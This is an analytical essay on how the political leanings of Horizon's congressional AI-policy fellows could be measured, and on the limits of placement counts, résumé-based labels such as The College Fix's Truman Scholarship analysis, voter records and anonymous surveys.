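Whether chance matters depends on the question. If the question is how many of these fellows worked for Republicans, the answer is nine, and a complete count needs no margin of error. The newspaper may have missed some committee staff, but the formula for random samples can't measure that kind of counting mistake.

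A reader needs a margin of error to infer a tendency from the fifteen posts, such as that Republican offices are keener on Horizon's fellows or that the next cohort will also go mostly to Republicans. If each post were an independent draw, nine Republican posts out of fifteen would be consistent with a long-run Republican share anywhere from about 36% to 80%. That range is too wide to show a preference for either party.

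The placements may not be independent of each other, either. When a programme aims for equal numbers in each party's offices, as TechCongress does, each Republican placement makes the next one more likely to be Democratic.

### What the split shows and what it leaves out

The nine-to-six split does show that Horizon has access to both parties. Republican and Democratic offices were willing to take its fellows and have had them on hand to explain technical bills. Accepting a fellow is a weaker endorsement than hiring someone, because a fellow costs the office nothing. Critics who fear outside influence could fairly read the same figures as evidence that this influence reaches both parties.

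The party split counts every post equally, although some jobs in Congress have far more effect on legislation than others. Kao and Ji estimated how much the personal staff of House members matter by following about 2,800 staffers who changed offices between 2016 and 2022. If an office writes more bills after a staffer arrives, and the staffer's previous office writes fewer, the staffer probably caused some of the change. By this method, staff accounted for roughly 40% of the difference in the number of bills between more and less productive offices.

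That influence was very unevenly spread. The median staffer had almost no effect on the number of bills, while a handful had about as much as a typical representative. Staffers in most legislative jobs contributed three to four times as much as they would have in other jobs. As chiefs of staff, they contributed only about a third as much, presumably because they were busy running the office. A fellow who drafts bills may therefore affect legislation more than the chief of staff does, while one who answers constituents' letters may have almost no effect.

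A fellow on the majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee could do more for an AI bill than several fellows in the offices of junior members, but a count of placements gives each fellow the same weight. By one of Kao and Ji's estimates, personal staff accounted for only 20–25% of the difference between offices in how many of their bills got out of committee. They think this is plausible because committees have their own staff, who handle the text of bills at that stage.

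Counting the time fellows stay, rather than the number of fellows, can reverse a party split. Suppose Horizon's nine fellows with Republicans each stayed for one year and its six with Democrats each stayed for two. Republicans would have had nine years of help and Democrats twelve. Two years is a long time in the House, where the average staffer leaves Congress after just over two years and holds a given job title for 1.3. The extra year matters because Kao and Ji found no lasting effect on an office's output once a staffer had left.

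The count also omits what fellows do next. Founders Pledge reported that every fellow who had finished Horizon's programme by the time of its evaluation had stayed in policy or public service. Some fellows also change hosts during the programme. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), a fellow can spend one year at a think tank and the other in Congress, in either order. A count taken in one year could therefore miss a congressional post that a fellow takes up the next year.

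A fellow's own beliefs may matter more on some issues than on others. Kao and Ji also estimated the ideology of staffers from the bills their offices produced. Representatives accounted for most of the differences between offices on the main left–right divide, but staff accounted for about 80% on issues that divide the parties less. AI policy doesn't yet split neatly along party lines, so fellows' views could count for more there than on taxes or abortion. But Kao and Ji did not study AI bills, and their data come from the House payroll, which would not include fellows paid by an outside programme.

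### Reading politics off a résumé

Reporters and researchers can look for other clues, such as where fellows worked before. Critics of the Truman Scholarship have tried this on a large scale. The scholarship is a federal programme that is supposed to be nonpartisan, and it helps pay for graduate school for about 60 students a year who plan careers in public service.

In *Truman Scholarship testimony*, Kabbany told a House committee that The College Fix, a news site about higher education, had searched the biographies and LinkedIn profiles of the 2015 and 2016 winners. It found that 42 of the 112 had ties to Democratic politicians or liberal groups and four had worked for Republicans or conservative organisations. It could not classify the other 66.

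Of the 112 scholars, 46 had a known leaning, and among them liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than ten to one. The leaning of the other 66 was unknown. If they were all conservative, conservatives would make up 70 of the 112. That is implausible, but the search can't rule it out, and students with no political work on their profiles may well differ from those who interned for a campaign.

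The longer record, from 2015 to 2025, is stronger evidence. The College Fix classified 397 of the 653 winners as liberal and 29 as conservative. Even if the remaining 227 were all conservative, liberals would still make up 61%. This holds only if the 397 labels are right, and The College Fix seems to have applied the liberal label more loosely over time. For the first two classes, Kabbany mentions only ties to politicians and organisations. By 2018 the liberal group included people whose main interest was a cause that some conservatives also work on, such as climate change or food insecurity.

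The labels also rely on inferring people's politics from where they worked, which fails for Horizon's fellows. The College Fix counted an internship with Senator Bill Cassidy as evidence that a scholar was a Republican. By the same rule, nine Horizon fellows would be Republicans and six would be Democrats. Some of the 2015 and 2016 winners had interned at Barack Obama's White House, when students who wanted White House experience had no Republican alternative. The College Fix also listed Brookings as a liberal think tank and Heritage as a conservative one. Horizon has placed fellows at both, so the rule would label those fellows liberal or conservative too.

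The Truman Foundation (2024) made a similar objection when the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank, published a separate analysis that sorted winners by the issues that interested them. The foundation wrote that students may work for a politician because they share the politician's beliefs or because they want the experience. It added that AEI's method would label a Naval Academy student progressive for studying the environmental effects of nuclear-powered ships.

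These are good reasons to distrust the party label on any one person, but they are less convincing as an explanation for a gap of 397 to 29. If students took internships without regard to party, many more should have worked in Republican offices, especially when Republicans controlled Congress. The foundation's better argument is that nobody knows the applicants' politics. The foundation can choose only from the students whom colleges nominate, so a lopsided group of winners doesn't show that the judges were biased. The same applies to Horizon, whose applicants' politics are also unknown.

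Later jobs seem more informative than early internships because people choose them more freely. The College Fix found that, of the 357 winners from 2015 to 2020, 226 had gone into jobs tied to left-wing causes or the Democratic platform, four had worked for Republican or conservative ones, and 127 were unknown. Kabbany summarised this as 35 Democratic jobs for each Republican one. Hess, who also criticised the scholarship in testimony to Congress, gave the ratio as 56 to 1, which matches the number of people in each group.

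Congressional fellows' later jobs, though, may partly reflect the chance involved in their first placement. Offices prefer to hire people with Capitol Hill experience, and if parties are reluctant to take each other's staff, a fellow who happened to start with a Republican will get more offers from Republicans. After five years, the fellow's résumé could look like a committed Republican's, even if their first choice had been a Democrat who hired someone else.

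Former employers outside politics are even weaker evidence. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked about fellows who had come from large AI companies, Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that having worked for such a company doesn't mean supporting it, and that some former employees criticize it.

### Voter files and donations

Voter registration comes closer to party identification, because it records a choice the person made. Economists have linked the personnel records of nearly all federal employees to information about their party leanings. A few mistaken matches make little difference among so many people, but with fifteen fellows, mistaking one for a stranger of the same name would change the result by almost seven percentage points.

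Party registration is also a limited guide to fellows' politics in the places where many of them live. Virginia doesn't register voters by party. In the District of Columbia, the Democratic primary usually decides who wins local office, so a conservative who wants a say in city politics has a reason to register as a Democrat. Other fellows will still be registered in their home states with the party they chose at eighteen.

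Donation records are probably even less informative, since they are sparse even for well-paid staff at AI companies, and most of Horizon's fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023. A large gift to a partisan candidate would be good evidence of a fellow's politics, but the lack of one would be almost no evidence at all.

### Asking the fellows

The simplest way to learn the fellows' politics is to ask them. The Truman Foundation has refused to do this since its first class in 1977 because it says party has no bearing on who deserves the award. In Times Higher Education's *US Republicans allege bias in prestigious scholarships*, the official in charge of selection said the staff often do not know what the scholars believe.

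This policy protects applicants, but it left the foundation without figures of its own to answer outsiders who guessed the scholars' politics anyway. In the Washington Examiner's *Congress looks to reform Truman Scholarship* (2025), Kabbany described an impression that several Republican lawmakers wanted to close the programme.

Horizon would be unwise to ask about party on its application form. Applicants would reasonably suspect that the answer affected their chances, and some would name whichever party they thought the programme needed more of. Horizon says it does not screen for ideology, which would be harder to believe if it collected the information needed to screen. If a list of fellows' names and politics leaked, people could also lose jobs, particularly while the administration is hostile to effective altruism.

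An anonymous survey after the fellowship avoids most of these problems, and Costa's study shows how to run one. The university center had the former fellows' email addresses and sent out the survey link. Costa saw the answers but not the addresses, and the survey kept names separate from responses. In CalMatters' *Partisan differences aside, California’s fellowship program trains Republicans and Democrats*, Costa explained that the survey included only one question about partisanship because revealing the main topic of the study could bias the other answers. Still, one of the six former fellows Costa interviewed by telephone preferred not to name a party.

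A low response rate could ruin such a survey. The Legislative Branch Capacity Working Group's *Congressional Capacity Survey* promised strict confidentiality when it asked congressional staff about their policy views and careers in 2017, but only 441 of 8,485 replied, or about 5%. LegBranch's *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (2018) describes a survey that got 525 replies from more than 12,000 staff. At those rates, Horizon would hear from about five of its 100 or so fellows and alumni, or 13 at the California rate.

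Horizon could probably do much better, because it knows its fellows personally and could explain why the answers mattered. The harder problem is keeping people anonymous in a small group. If Horizon published a table showing one conservative among the fellows on Democratic committee staffs, colleagues could probably work out who it was. Publishing a single total for all fellows and alumni would be safer, but it would not show how many work across party lines.

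A technique called randomised response offers more protection at a high price in accuracy. Each fellow privately tosses a coin and answers "yes, I lean right" if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the fellow answers truthfully. No individual "yes" reveals anything for certain, but since about half of the group will say yes because of the coin, the true number can be estimated as

right-leaning fellows ≈ 2 × (number who say yes) − (number who answer).

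If all 100 people took part and 20 of them leaned right, the estimate would usually fall between 2 and 38. An estimate that rough can distinguish a balanced group from an overwhelmingly left-leaning one but not much more, and the method would be useless for fifteen congressional fellows.

An ordinary anonymous question, asked by an outside organisation and reported as one total, therefore seems the best option. The result would be useful but would not satisfy everyone. The Washington Examiner reported in May 2026 on Humans First, a conservative campaign for AI regulation that grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety. Its leader, Amy Kremer, is clearly a conservative, having helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Some of Trump's allies still suspected the group of being a front for effective altruists because of its early funding. Kremer replied that the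 group had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation provided that funding, and that it had separated from the Center for AI Safety before she joined.
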